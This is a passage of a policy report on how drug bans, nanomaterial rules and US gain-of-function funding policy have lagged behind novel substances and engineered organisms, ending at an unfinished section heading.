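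Some evidence suggests that the American class ban discouraged new fentanyl analogues. GAO found in 2021 that police were encountering fewer analogues that had no individual listing, though it did not establish why. Law enforcement officials said the ban had reduced the incentive to make them. But the main drug in the American crisis was fentanyl itself, which had been scheduled for decades. Federal sentencing cases for fentanyl trafficking rose from 895 in fiscal year 2019 to 3,639 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*. Fentanyl-related substances accounted for two cases in 2019 and one in 2020. China's 2019 control also had a mixed result. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl to the United States largely stopped, but Mexican groups made the drug instead, with ingredients from Chinese suppliers.

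Critics quoted in *FEDagent's HALT Fentanyl Act Signed into Law* asked what the 2025 Act would change after seven years of temporary control. It will probably have little effect on supply, but it settles that certain mandatory minimum sentences apply to the whole class of fentanyl-related substances.

Bans that define drugs by chemical structure also need updating when new drugs fall outside the definition. In July 2022, ACMD (2022) recommended a generic control on nitazenes in Britain. ACMD (2023) noted that a nitazene outside the proposed definition had appeared in the country by late 2023, before the government had enacted the control. The control took effect in January 2025, and that October ACMD (2025) reported new nitazenes that it did not cover.

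Germany updated its own definitions to cover the orphines, including variants that nobody had yet reported, in a partly successful attempt to anticipate what suppliers would do next. But one branch of the family still falls outside the definitions, as ACMD pointed out when drafting the British version. UNODC reports that a drug from that branch has appeared in German vapes.

### Banning an effect

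In 2010, Ireland instead made it a crime to sell a psychoactive substance, whatever its structure, if the seller knows that it is for human consumption or is reckless about whether it is. Most of the country's hundred or so "head shops", which sold these drugs openly, closed within months.

Britain followed with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. The Act covers any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition includes everyday products such as coffee, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines, along with drugs that other laws already control. It bans making or supplying any other psychoactive substance for consumption, but bans possession only in prison.

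The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) examined the Act's first two years. Within six months, 31 head shops had shut and 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs. Use among adults fell considerably, mostly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 were taking them. Prices seem to have risen. But street dealers took over much of the trade, use stayed high among prisoners and homeless people, and samples became more potent, as they did elsewhere. Deaths linked to these drugs fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland.

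The Home Office concluded that the Act had met most of its main aims. The campaign group Transform read the same review as an admission of failure, and its *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) stressed that the "cat and mouse" of new drugs replacing banned ones had continued. They were looking at different aims, as the Act clearly ended open sale but did not stop new drugs from arriving.

It is less certain how much of the fall in use came from the Act. The ban applied everywhere at once, which left no comparison group. One police officer recalled that 14 of the 24 shops in his area had shut in the week before the Act took effect, even without a warning letter. In December 2016 the government also moved the newest synthetic cannabinoids, one of the most popular groups, to the older and harsher drug law.

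An effect-based ban applies to a new drug from the first day, but the authorities cannot enforce it until someone has tested the drug. To prosecute, they need a matching reference sample and evidence that the drug is psychoactive, usually from laboratory tests on its action. If nobody has done those tests, the police have to decide whether the case justifies commissioning them.

Cychlorphine shows how much the designs differ in regulatory lag, counted here from June 2024, when the drug had probably reached Europe.

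| Country | Control | In force for cychlorphine | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Effect-based | On arrival | None |
| United Kingdom | Effect-based | On arrival | None |
| Sweden | By name, as goods dangerous to health | December 2024 | 6 months |
| Germany | Generic | October 2025 | 16 months |
| Estonia | By name | February 2026 | 20 months |
| United Kingdom | By name, temporary order | June 2026 | 24 months |

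Sixteen EU countries told the EUDA in the spring of 2026 that they had no controls on cychlorphine. Estonia, which was slow to ban it, reported 24 of the 31 European deaths. England, where a ban was already in force, had more than 15 deaths involving orphines in about a year, in a population some forty times larger than Estonia's. The law does not explain the whole difference, because Estonia had many people who injected synthetic opioids long before cychlorphine appeared. But England's ban did not keep the drug out, and ministers there still wanted to name it in law, partly because this would double the maximum sentence for supply from seven years to 14.

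### New Zealand's licences

New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act 2013 banned these products by default, but a maker could get one approved for sale, much as a drug company does with a medicine, by showing that it posed no more than a low risk of harm. Supporters hoped this would reward suppliers for finding safer drugs rather than ones that had not yet been banned.

While officials worked out the tests, they let several dozen existing products stay on sale with interim approval. Complaints grew quickly about those products and about the people who gathered outside the shops. In May 2014 Parliament cancelled every interim approval. After protests over animal testing, it also barred the regulator from using animal studies as evidence that a product was safe enough. Applicants then had no obvious way to produce the evidence the law demanded. The regulator has apparently never given a product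 full approval.

The scheme is hard to judge as an experiment because no full licence application succeeded. Although it offered an expensive route to a licence, in practice it banned substances based on their effects. Whatever its makers intended, licensing is only a real option if applicants can pass the required test.

### Do bans create successors?

The most common objection to these bans is displacement, the claim that each one leads to a less-known and possibly more dangerous successor. The best recent evidence comes from opioids. Nitazenes began to spread in 2019, the year China controlled the fentanyls. European countries seized 380 nitazene tablets in 2022, 23,000 in 2023 and more than 50,000 in 2024, according to the EUDA. After China controlled the nitazenes in July 2025, detections of orphines increased, which UNODC considers consistent with "adaptive substitution". Of the 31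 European deaths with cychlorphine, an orphine, one was in August 2024 and the other 30 were between August 2025 and March 2026.

However, cychlorphine was in Europe at least a year before the Chinese ban, so the ban cannot explain why the drug arrived, though it may explain why it spread. ACMD describes suppliers exploring the orphines as more and more countries controlled fentanyls and nitazenes, which would fit an earlier start. Alternatively, suppliers may have anticipated the Chinese ban.

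Better detection could also explain part of the increase. The EUDA placed the drug under intensive monitoring in March 2025 and began sending reference samples to national laboratories that October, in the middle of the apparent surge. But better detection alone is unlikely to explain a rise as large as the one in Latvia, where cychlorphine was in 6% of the used syringes tested in late 2024 and 56% of those tested a year later.

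Nitazenes are also still being supplied. UNODC reports that a new one, protodesnitazene, has reached nine countries on five continents, which suggests that China's ban did not push suppliers out of nitazenes altogether.

New drugs kept appearing in Britain after its effect-based ban of 2016, though the Home Office had only a small number of samples to go on. The ban covers unlisted molecules too, so new drugs should have stopped appearing there if legal loopholes were the only reason for making them. The Home Office suggested that suppliers still wanted to avoid the heavier penalties of the older drug law, or that they were designing drugs to get around other countries' laws and those drugs also reached Britain. The second explanation seems more likely because the trade is global and Britain is only one of its markets.

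Bans can also shift use towards older drugs. The American class ban was followed by more fentanyl, and British researchers heard from homeless and other vulnerable users who had gone back to traditional drugs after 2016. Bans in a large producing country probably affect which drug dominates next, but the evidence is too weak to say that any particular ban led to a particular successor.

When a successor takes over, it can do more harm because it is unfamiliar. UNODC expects standard test strips and routine urine screens to miss cychlorphine, so users and doctors would not get the warning they get with fentanyl. Naloxone, the usual antidote for opioid overdoses, should still work, but there is little clinical data on its use against cychlorphine.

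### The cost to medical research

A ban on a whole family of molecules inevitably covers some that are harmless, and perhaps some that would make good medicines. The conservative group Right on Crime argued that a simple extension of the American class ban could inhibit valuable research. The orphines show that this concern is realistic. Janssen's work on related structures also produced droperidol and benperidol, which have little opioid activity and became antipsychotic medicines. ACMD had to word its definition to exclude drugs such as these. It also asked the medicines regulator whether anyone was testing or importing the orphines themselves, and nobody was. Checks like this can't protect medicines that haven't been discovered yet.

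Legislators have mostly tried to protect research through exemptions. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 exempts research, and the Home Office knew of no case in which the Act had harmed research. British scientists still need a licence to work with drugs under a temporary order. In the United States, GAO found that the DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study fentanyl-related substances between 2018 and 2021, though researchers complained about how long it took. This is only moderately reassuring, because the 28 exclude any scientists who chose another topic because of the paperwork.

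The 2025 Act made the American procedure easier for all Schedule I drugs. A scientist already registered for Schedule I or II drugs can start work 30 days after sending a notice. If the scientist has no such registration, the DEA has 45 days to respond. Someone already studying a drug when it enters Schedule I can continue if they hold a Schedule I registration and apply within 90 days. Registered researchers can also make small quantities for their own studies.

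The fast route is open only to research that has certain federal funding or the Food and Drug Administration's permission to test a drug in people, so it excludes most early company-funded work. The notice must also give the name and quantity of each substance. A self-driving laboratory chooses its molecules as it runs, so it could not supply that list in advance.

Getting a harmless drug out of the class is harder. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act has no quick procedure for removing substances that turn out to carry little risk of abuse, though several bills would have created one. The DEA can still remove them through ordinary rulemaking. A broad ban would hinder research less if harmless drugs could be removed faster, and the slow removal process seems a fairer target for critics than the breadth of the ban.

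### Evaders and inventors

These drugs differ from most products of automated science because their makers chose them to get around the law. Suppliers read the schedules and definitions, sold through anonymous websites and printed misleading labels. A company with a new catalyst or a self-healing wall panel usually wants a patent, insurance and customers who can find it. It may benefit from a gap in the rules, as Pivot Bio did, but it has no reason to redesign its product every time a regulator closes one. The speed at which new drugs got ahead of the bans is therefore a poor guide to how fast ordinary inventions would get ahead of regulation.

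The drugs were also easier to define. A psychoactive drug sells because of its effect on the mind, so legislators knew which effect to ban before they knew the molecule. The harmful effect of a new material is usually an accident that neither the maker nor the regulator has thought to look for, so it is hard to write a law that bans it.

Evidence of harm also came quickly, because people swallowed or injected these substances within weeks of their manufacture, and poisonings and deaths soon followed. Early warning systems rely on those cases and on samples seized by police. A material that caused cancer after twenty years would produce no cluster of overdoses, and police would not be seizing it.

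## What happened when a familiar substance gained new properties at the nanoscale?

Asbestos cancers usually appear decades after someone breathes in the fibres, and builders had put asbestos into millions of homes before doctors established the link. In the early 2000s some scientists feared that nanomaterials might do something similar. These materials consist of particles measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Many are familiar substances, such as carbon, silver or titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint. Chemical laws mostly identify a substance by its name and composition, which don't change when the substance is ground into smaller particles.

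### Why particle size can change a hazard

A solid reacts and dissolves at its surface, and smaller particles have more surface for their weight. For round particles, the surface area of a gram is 6 divided by the product of the density and the diameter, so particles a tenth as wide have ten times the surface. A gram of titanium dioxide has about 7 square metres of surface if its particles are 200 nanometres across, a typical size for pigment, and about 70 square metres if they are 20 nanometres across.

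A particle's shape also affects how harmful it is. Immune cells called macrophages clear the lungs by swallowing particles and carrying them away. A macrophage can't enclose a stiff fibre longer than itself, and its failed attempts cause inflammation. Compact particles are easier to swallow, but a large enough quantity can overwhelm the cells. Both problems depend on the material persisting in the lung. Very fine table salt would dissolve there within moments, whereas titanium dioxide and carbon hardly dissolve at all.

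A particle's effects also depend on factors such as its surface chemistry and the layer of proteins it picks up inside the body, according to the review *How AI Is Reshaping Two Decades of Nanomaterial Safety Testing* (Osama, 2026). Two powders with the same formula and particle size may therefore have different effects.

American law treated only some nanoscale materials as new chemicals, which a company must submit to the EPA for review before making them. In 2008 the agency decided that a nanoscale form of a chemical already on its inventory was not new if it had the same molecular identity. Nanoscale titanium dioxide could therefore go on sale without that review. Carbon nanotubes, which are sheets of carbon atoms rolled into cylinders, could count as new because their atoms are arranged differently from those in graphite.

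### From the first warning to the first data

The delay is usually measured from *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a British report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. It described large benefits but also, as the Royal Society puts it, an immediate need for research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles. It also recommended regulation to control exposure to them, but the main rules came much later.

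| Date | Step | Years after the report |
|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | British academies call for research and exposure controls | 0 |
| October 2011 | EU recommends a common definition of "nanomaterial" | 7 |
| July 2013 | EU cosmetics law requires labels to identify nanomaterials | 9 |
| August 2017 | US reporting rule takes effect | 13 |
| January 2020 | REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires data on nanoscale forms | 15 |
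| June 2022 | EU revises its definition | 18 |

The lag is longer when counted from the material's appearance. A Japanese physicist's 1991 paper brought carbon nanotubes to wide attention, 26 years before the American reporting rule and 28 before the REACH requirements. But the general law on new chemicals was already in force, so some control of nanotubes in the United States began much earlier than the rule written for nanomaterials. The EPA has reviewed almost 300 notices for new nanoscale materials since January 2005, according to Nanotechnology Now's *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials*.

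The 2017 rule was meant to cover the older substances. It required companies to report what they already knew about the nanoscale materials they made or processed, including volumes, uses and health data, but not to run new tests. By mid-2025 the EPA had received only 90 notifications, mostly for metals and metal oxides. The rule exempts materials that a company had already reported as new chemicals and those with no unique or novel properties. The low count could mean that few materials had to be reported, or that companies interpreted the second exemption broadly.

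Since 2020, the EU's REACH regulation has required companies that register a substance to describe its nanoscale forms separately, including their size, shape and surface treatment, and to supply safety data that cover them. One chemical name can now have several sets of data, so REACH has partly moved from classifying substances by identity to classifying them by form.

### How the 50% test works

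The EU had to define which materials these duties cover. Its 2022 definition of a nanomaterial, reproduced by the regulatory news service Chemycal, covers solid particles, whether loose or clumped together. A material qualifies if at least 50% of its particles, by number, meet a size test. Most particles meet it if at least one external dimension is between 1 and 100 nanometres. Extra clauses cover very thin fibres and plates.

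Suppose a laboratory measures 1,000 particles of a white powder under an electron microscope and finds that they are all roughly spherical.

| Diameter | Number of particles | Share of the mass |
|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | 300 | 0.3% |
| 80 nm | 220 | 1.7% |
| 150 nm | 280 | 14.6% |
| 300 nm | 200 | 83.4% |

The two smallest sizes account for 520 particles, or 52%, so the powder is a nanomaterial, although those particles make up only 2% of its mass. If the maker removed 50 of the 40-nanometre particles, the powder would lose about 0.05% of its mass and have 470 of these small particles out of 950, or 49.5%. It would no longer be a nanomaterial and the extra duties would no longer apply, even though its effect on the lungs would probably not have changed much.

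Measurement error makes the boundary even less certain. With 1,000 particles, sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way, so two competent laboratories could classify the same powder differently. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service, has produced certified samples of titanium dioxide and barium sulfate to make such testing more reliable.

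The European Commission's 50% threshold was a compromise. In its 2011 recommendation, the Commission acknowledged that there was no unequivocal scientific basis for a particular figure. Its scientific advisers had suggested 0.15%, which would have covered both versions of the powder above, but the Commission chose 50% because so many materials would have met the lower threshold.

From 2013 to 2021, the European Commission reviewed whether to raise or lower the 50% threshold in its definition of nanomaterial, and decided to keep it, according to its *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022). ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational health, called the revised definition too restrictive and warned that it could weaken health protection.

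The Commission's recommended definition is not binding and has been slow to enter EU law. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that agrees common methods for testing chemicals, collects progress reports from governments. In the OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026), the EU reports that the European Parliament refused to align the definition in food law with the Commission's. In mid-2025 REACH still used the 2011 version. A powder near the boundary could therefore be a nanomaterial under one EU law and an ordinary ingredient under another.

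### Nanotubes that behaved like asbestos

Early investors in carbon nanotubes often assumed that the material was no more hazardous than graphite. In 2008 Craig Poland of the University of Edinburgh and his colleagues tested whether nanotubes followed the same pattern as asbestos. Long asbestos fibres inflame the mesothelium, the membrane around the lungs and other organs, while short ones have little effect.

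Researchers injected the abdomens of mice with long or short asbestos or with one of four nanotube samples, two long and two short, according to National Geographic's *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos*. They used the lining of the abdomen as a stand-in for the lining around the lungs. They then washed out the cavity and examined the fluid and tissue. Long fibres of either material produced strong inflammation and granulomas, which are clumps of immune cells that form around something the body can't remove. Short asbestos and short or tangled nanotubes did not.

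This was good evidence that length mattered more than chemistry, since long nanotubes acted more like long asbestos than like short nanotubes. It was much weaker evidence about cancer in people. Science News' *Asbestos-like nanotubes* pointed out that the injection gave the fibres direct access to the membrane, and that the lesions were an early and nonspecific symptom of asbestos toxicity. The experiment did not show how many fibres a worker would inhale, or how many would travel from the airways to the membrane.

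Classification took longer and followed the same distinction. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified one type of long, rigid nanotube, MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans. It found too little evidence to classify the others. In 2022 the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee went further and supported classifying multi-walled carbon nanotubes within a stated range of lengths and widths as "presumed" carcinogens.

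That range covers widths from 30 to 3,000 nanometres. It leaves out many of the thinnest tubes, which tend to bend and tangle, and includes some that are too wide to be nanomaterials. Once assessors had evidence about the mechanism, they largely disregarded the 100-nanometre line when they drew the boundary. Asbestos law provided a precedent, since it covers certain minerals in their fibrous form but generally not as blockier crystals.

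### The titanium dioxide case

Titanium dioxide caused regulators more trouble because its particles are compact and their effects depend on quantity. In May 2016, France proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed carcinogen if inhaled. The chemicals agency's committee recommended the weaker category of suspected carcinogen in September 2017. The Commission adopted that category in a regulation dated October 2019, for powders in which at least 1% of the particles were 10 micrometres or less across. Ten micrometres is a hundred times the upper end of the nanoscale, so the classification covered fine dust generally as well as nanomaterials.

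The decisive evidence came from a 1995 experiment in which rats breathed very fine titanium dioxide for two years, at about 10 milligrams per cubic metre of air. Lung tumours developed in 32 of 100 exposed rats, compared with one of 217 controls. Critics argued that the result was unreliable because the dose had filled the rats' lungs with too much dust.

To check this, the committee estimated the volume of dust the lungs had held by dividing the dust's mass by the density of single particles. But particles this small stick together in loose clumps with gaps inside, so a given mass takes up more room. If the clumps were half as dense as the particles, the true volume would be twice the committee's estimate.

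Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued. In *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the classification for two reasons. The first was the error about density. The second was that titanium dioxide lacked the "intrinsic property" to cause cancer that the law requires of a carcinogen. The court interpreted this as a property that a substance has "in and of itself", and found that the hazard arose only from respirable particles of a certain form and size, in quantities that overloaded the lungs. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), adds that regulators had taken form into account for other substances, but that properties specific to those substances had still been decisive.

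France and the Commission appealed. The higher court dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025, but on narrower grounds, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025). It held that the lower court had gone too far by deciding for itself which density was appropriate. The annulment stood because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors, including the clumping. That error was enough to decide the case, so the higher court did not rule on the meaning of "intrinsic".

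That leaves open the more important question of whether a substance's intrinsic properties include hazards that come from its form or physical state. Tamara Ćapeta, the court's Advocate General, had advised it that they must. She also considered the level of exposure irrelevant to classifying a hazard, which fits the usual distinction between hazard and risk.

The General Court had a stronger argument, though. Other dusts that dissolve poorly and have little chemical toxicity seem to affect rats the same way. If so, the hazard comes from fine dust in general, and a cancer label for titanium dioxide alone could push manufacturers towards another powder that is no safer. EU law classifies substances and mixtures, so it has no obvious place for a hazard that many unrelated substances share because of their particle size.

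It is also uncertain whether people are at risk. RIVM (2025), the Dutch public health institute, notes that some scientists think rat lungs respond differently from human ones and that people are unlikely to inhale enough to overload their lungs. It still supports the classification as a precaution, because current knowledge cannot rule out tumours after high exposure. RIVM also expects the ruling to affect how regulators evaluate similar substances.

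Other laws still restrict the pigment. The EU banned it as a food additive in 2022, after food safety scientists could not rule out damage to DNA. Food law requires an additive to be safe, so the Commission could act on that doubt without proving that the pigment belonged to a hazard class.

### Were the rules too late?

Critics of the delay can point to how much testing and assessment remains unfinished. In 2009 the OECD reviewed its standard chemical tests and found that many worked for nanomaterials, sometimes with conditions, but that some were inadequate because laboratories could not reliably measure, dose or track the particles. In August 2026 it published guidance on adapting tests of toxicokinetics, meaning how a substance enters, moves through and leaves the body (Bergeson, 2026, *OECD Posts Guidance Document on Toxicokinetics to Accommodate Testing of (Nano)particles*). That September,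 the EU's nanomaterials observatory released a study that found gaps in knowledge about nanomaterials in flame retardants (Bergeson, 2026, *EUON Study Identifies Knowledge Gaps on Nanomaterials Used in Flame Retardants*). Canada is still assessing nanoscale zinc oxide and titanium dioxide that are already on its market.

The opposing view is that existing law coped and the worst fears did not come true. The EPA could not wait for complete data on each new nanotube, so it limited exposure. Its orders typically require protective equipment for workers, prohibit releases to surface water or directly to air, and allow only the uses described in the company's notice. It later extends these limits to other companies, as it did for one multi-walled nanotube in July 2026, according to Nanotechnology Now's *EPA Issues Final SNUR for Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes (P-22-163)*. Canada imposed conditions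 on a multi-walled nanotube in March 2025 because inhaling it could be dangerous.

Measured exposures offer some reassurance too. Austrian researchers shredded lithium-ion batteries containing single-walled nanotubes to see whether recycling would release them. Shredding did release nanotubes, but the OECD reports that workplace concentrations stayed below the recommended US limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre. A nanotube manufacturer commissioned the study. The tests were done at laboratory scale, so exposures in a real recycling plant could be higher.

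No epidemic of disease from nanomaterials has been found. This is fairly strong evidence that early fears about quickly appearing harms were exaggerated, but weak evidence about cancer. Mesothelioma, the cancer most closely associated with asbestos, usually takes 20 to 50 years to develop, and factories began making nanotubes by the tonne only in the 2000s. Few workers were first exposed long enough ago for such a cancer to have appeared.

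Existing law arguably worked best for nanotubes in the United States, where regulators could treat them as new and control exposure before they understood the hazard. It arguably worked less well for nanoscale forms of old substances, which companies could sell for years without telling regulators that anything had changed. Automated science could produce many more of these forms, because a self-driving laboratory can vary a particle's size, shape and coating in every run without changing its formula. REACH allows companies to group similar nanoscale forms and share data among them, but the Commission has already found this difficult to apply and plans to revise it.

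## What replaced lists of dangerous pathogens in gain-of-function research?

A virus can become more hazardous without changing its name. In 2011, two research teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. This is called gain-of-function research because it gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. Much of it is harmless, but experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous are disputed. They may help scientists predict how a virus will evolve and prepare vaccines, but an enhanced virus could escape from the laboratory.

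No US law specifically regulates gain-of-function research. Instead, the government has attached conditions to federal research funding and rewritten them several times since 2011. The conditions have shifted from naming pathogens towards describing what an experiment might produce.

### From 15 agents to an executive order

The flu researchers voluntarily halted their work in January 2012 and resumed a year later. During the pause, the government issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning work whose results someone could misuse as a weapon. The policy covered a project only if it involved one of 15 named agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus or the plague bacterium, and was also likely to produce one of seven outcomes, such as a more contagious agent. It did not cover experiments on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, because they were not among the 15. Two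 more documents followed in February 2013, covering certain pathogens and toxins including H5N1, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

In October 2014 the Obama administration paused new funding for gain-of-function work on flu, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause covered no new pathogens other than the two coronaviruses. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), critics have long argued that the pause and the policies that followed failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments.

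A review process replaced the pause in December 2017, after six years of debate by Klotz and Koblentz's count. A panel in the Department of Health and Human Services would weigh the risks and benefits of the riskiest projects before the department funded them. The framework covered enhanced pathogens that were likely to be both highly contagious and highly virulent, rather than pathogens on a list. Covid-19 showed the weakness of requiring both, because it kills a small proportion of the people it infects but spreads so easily that it killed millions. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times* that government advisers then proposed extending reviews to pathogens with lower fatality rates.

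Some research also escaped the rules because of who funded it. When a coronavirus study at Boston University caused alarm in 2022, university officials said it fell outside the rules because it had no federal funding, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

In May 2024 the White House merged the earlier rules into one policy with two tiers. One tier used a longer list of agents, and the other covered any pathogen that an experiment might turn into a pandemic threat. More studies would need special review, though the rules were narrower than those proposed the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy still did not cover most privately funded work.

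Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had pressed for tighter rules since the ferret experiments, gave the 2024 policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways than the old guidance". But *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports that 45 biosafety practitioners, who would have to apply the policy, found its language ambiguous.

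President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the policy and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. It defined this as research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, and it listed seven outcomes to look for.

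Most of the affected grants came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. In June 2025, NIH ended support for such projects in countries of concern and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest (*Implementation Update*, 2025). The Department of Agriculture wrote separate guidance for its researchers, according to Kuiken (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service. The new policy was due by September 2025 but arrived more than ten months late.

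### A definition without a list

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, describes itself as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It bans federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes are:

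1. making the agent more harmful, which a footnote extends to creating mirror organisms;
2. disrupting useful immunity to the agent, or a vaccine's protection against it;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
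7. creating or rebuilding an agent that has been eradicated or is extinct.

These match the seven outcomes of the 2012 policy almost word for word, but the new policy applies them to all biological agents instead of only 15. The 2017 framework and one tier of the 2024 policy had already defined pathogens by their properties. Cobb (2026), in *Washington Update*, a newsletter for a federation of scientific societies, is therefore only partly right to describe the earlier frameworks as built around a limited list of pathogens.

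The policy borrows its definition of "biological agent" from the criminal law on biological weapons. The definition covers microbes and infectious material, natural or engineered, that can harm any living thing or degrade food, water, equipment or "material of any kind". A virus that kills only bacteria would therefore qualify, as would a bacterium that digests plastic.

This breadth lets the policy cover a new virus without listing it, which the select agent list could not do for SARS-CoV-2 in 2019. But the policy covers an organism only if it is "capable of causing" harm, so a researcher has to know something about its hazards before deciding whether the policy applies. That is easy for a modified flu virus but harder for an organism with no close relatives.

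Several of the outcomes also describe ordinary research. The policy refers to "altering" an agent's host range, which includes narrowing it, so a weakened vaccine strain that could no longer infect its original host would count. Making a vaccine strain more stable would count too. Such work is exempt from the ban only if it does not meet the policy's other condition, that it "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

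The policy defines those "significant negative" consequences as "substantially negative" effects on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security, the environment or another critical system. Its example for public health is uncontrolled spread that causes a surge in hospital admissions and impairs the health system. Smaller harms to several sectors, including tourism and fishing, can add up to a significant one. The effects can include an "information hazard", so published results might count even if no organism left the laboratory. The policy gives no threshold in cases, deaths or dollars, and its definition does little to clarify how severe the effects must be.

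The term "risk-based" fits this second condition because it depends on how far a harm would spread. The seven outcomes mostly concern hazard, and together they work as an effect-based control.

A further test determines how likely an outcome must be. The policy defines "potential" by what people with relevant scientific expertise would generally expect. If the consequences for society could be serious, a project falls into one of three groups.

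| How likely the outcome is | Policy's term | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | None | Allowed |
| A "non-trivial likelihood" | Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed only if a national board's review finds that the project is not actually dangerous |
| A "substantial risk", or the purpose of the project | Dangerous gain-of-function research | Banned |

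The policy puts no number on either boundary, so scientists might disagree about whether a 1% chance of a pandemic is trivial or substantial. Experts already disagree about such cases. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that researchers had tried to use its Claude models to plan work on bird flu and other pathogens. Some security experts found this seriously alarming, but the virologist Kristian Andersen argued that much of the work resembled ordinary virology, according to Pandora Report's *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Legacy, US Dual-Use Oversight & WHO Biorisk Education* (2026).

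Effect-based drug bans have a similar weakness, because police need a laboratory test before they can prosecute. But the drug already exists, so a chemist can test it. Gain-of-function policy may forbid making a pathogen in order to test it, so researchers and reviewers have to predict the outcome. This will be hardest with the most unfamiliar designs.

### A new phage and a tuberculosis drug

Suppose a laboratory makes a phage like the ones King and colleagues designed with AI, and it infects a few more strains of a harmless laboratory bacterium than its natural relatives do. The phage is a biological agent because it kills bacteria, and its changed host range meets one of the seven outcomes. But killing a harmless laboratory bacterium would not fill hospitals or damage farming, so the project does not meet the second condition, and the researcher can declare it outside the policy. The 2012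 policy would have excluded the project faster because no phage was on its list, but it would have excluded a dangerous new virus just as fast.

Developers of a new tuberculosis drug will want to know how easily the bacteria become resistant to it. Producing resistance to a "clinically useful" treatment is one of the seven outcomes, but it is unclear whether an experimental drug is clinically useful yet. The consequences are also debatable, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, but resistance makes treatment harder.

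A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures. That would favour the project, but it is hard to reconcile with the policy's opening statement that some research should not happen "in any circumstance". Committees could reasonably disagree about whether the project is outside the policy or needs national review. A strict reader who thought resistance likely might even conclude that the policy bans it.

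### Who makes the judgement

Before applying for federal life sciences funding, the lead researcher must attest in writing whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. They must consider "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc." risks. Few biologists will find this list easy to apply. An official at their institution then certifies the application.

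If the project may qualify, the researcher writes a first analysis of its risks and benefits with an institutional committee of at least five people who have relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If an agency is considering funding the project, they add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The committee must review the plan at least once a year after an award.

That plan is meant to change the experiment until it no longer risks a banned outcome. The policy states that it is "not a plan on how to allow" dangerous or potentially dangerous research, but elsewhere the policy permits potentially dangerous research after review. Perhaps review is meant to turn every such project into an ordinary one, but the text does not make this clear.

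A single national board then reviews the project and makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the documents, if practicable. Agencies can ask for a 30-day review in a declared health or agricultural emergency or when the work is critical to national security. The policy calls the board an "independent third-party review body", but the funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it and the agencies make the final decision. GAO noted that two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would create an independent board that would have to approve the funding.

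The board must name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations. This partly addresses Lipsitch's 2024 objection that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

The board does not normally see projects that researchers declare harmless. Funding agencies are supposed to catch wrong attestations, and the board "may" audit a random sample of up to 25% of these negative attestations each year. It could comply by auditing none, and even at the full rate, a wrong attestation would have only a one in four chance of being audited. NIH alone receives tens of thousands of applications a year. Auditing a quarter of the negative attestations could therefore mean thousands of cases for one board, so the real rate will probably be much lower.

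A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. Grant terms must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This wording refers to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who lied to obtain money.

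If an experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Researchers can lose the same funding for failing to "recognize" such a result as for failing to report it. Unsure researchers therefore have good reason to declare too much, which would add to the board's workload, or to choose safer topics.

### Designs that exist only on a computer

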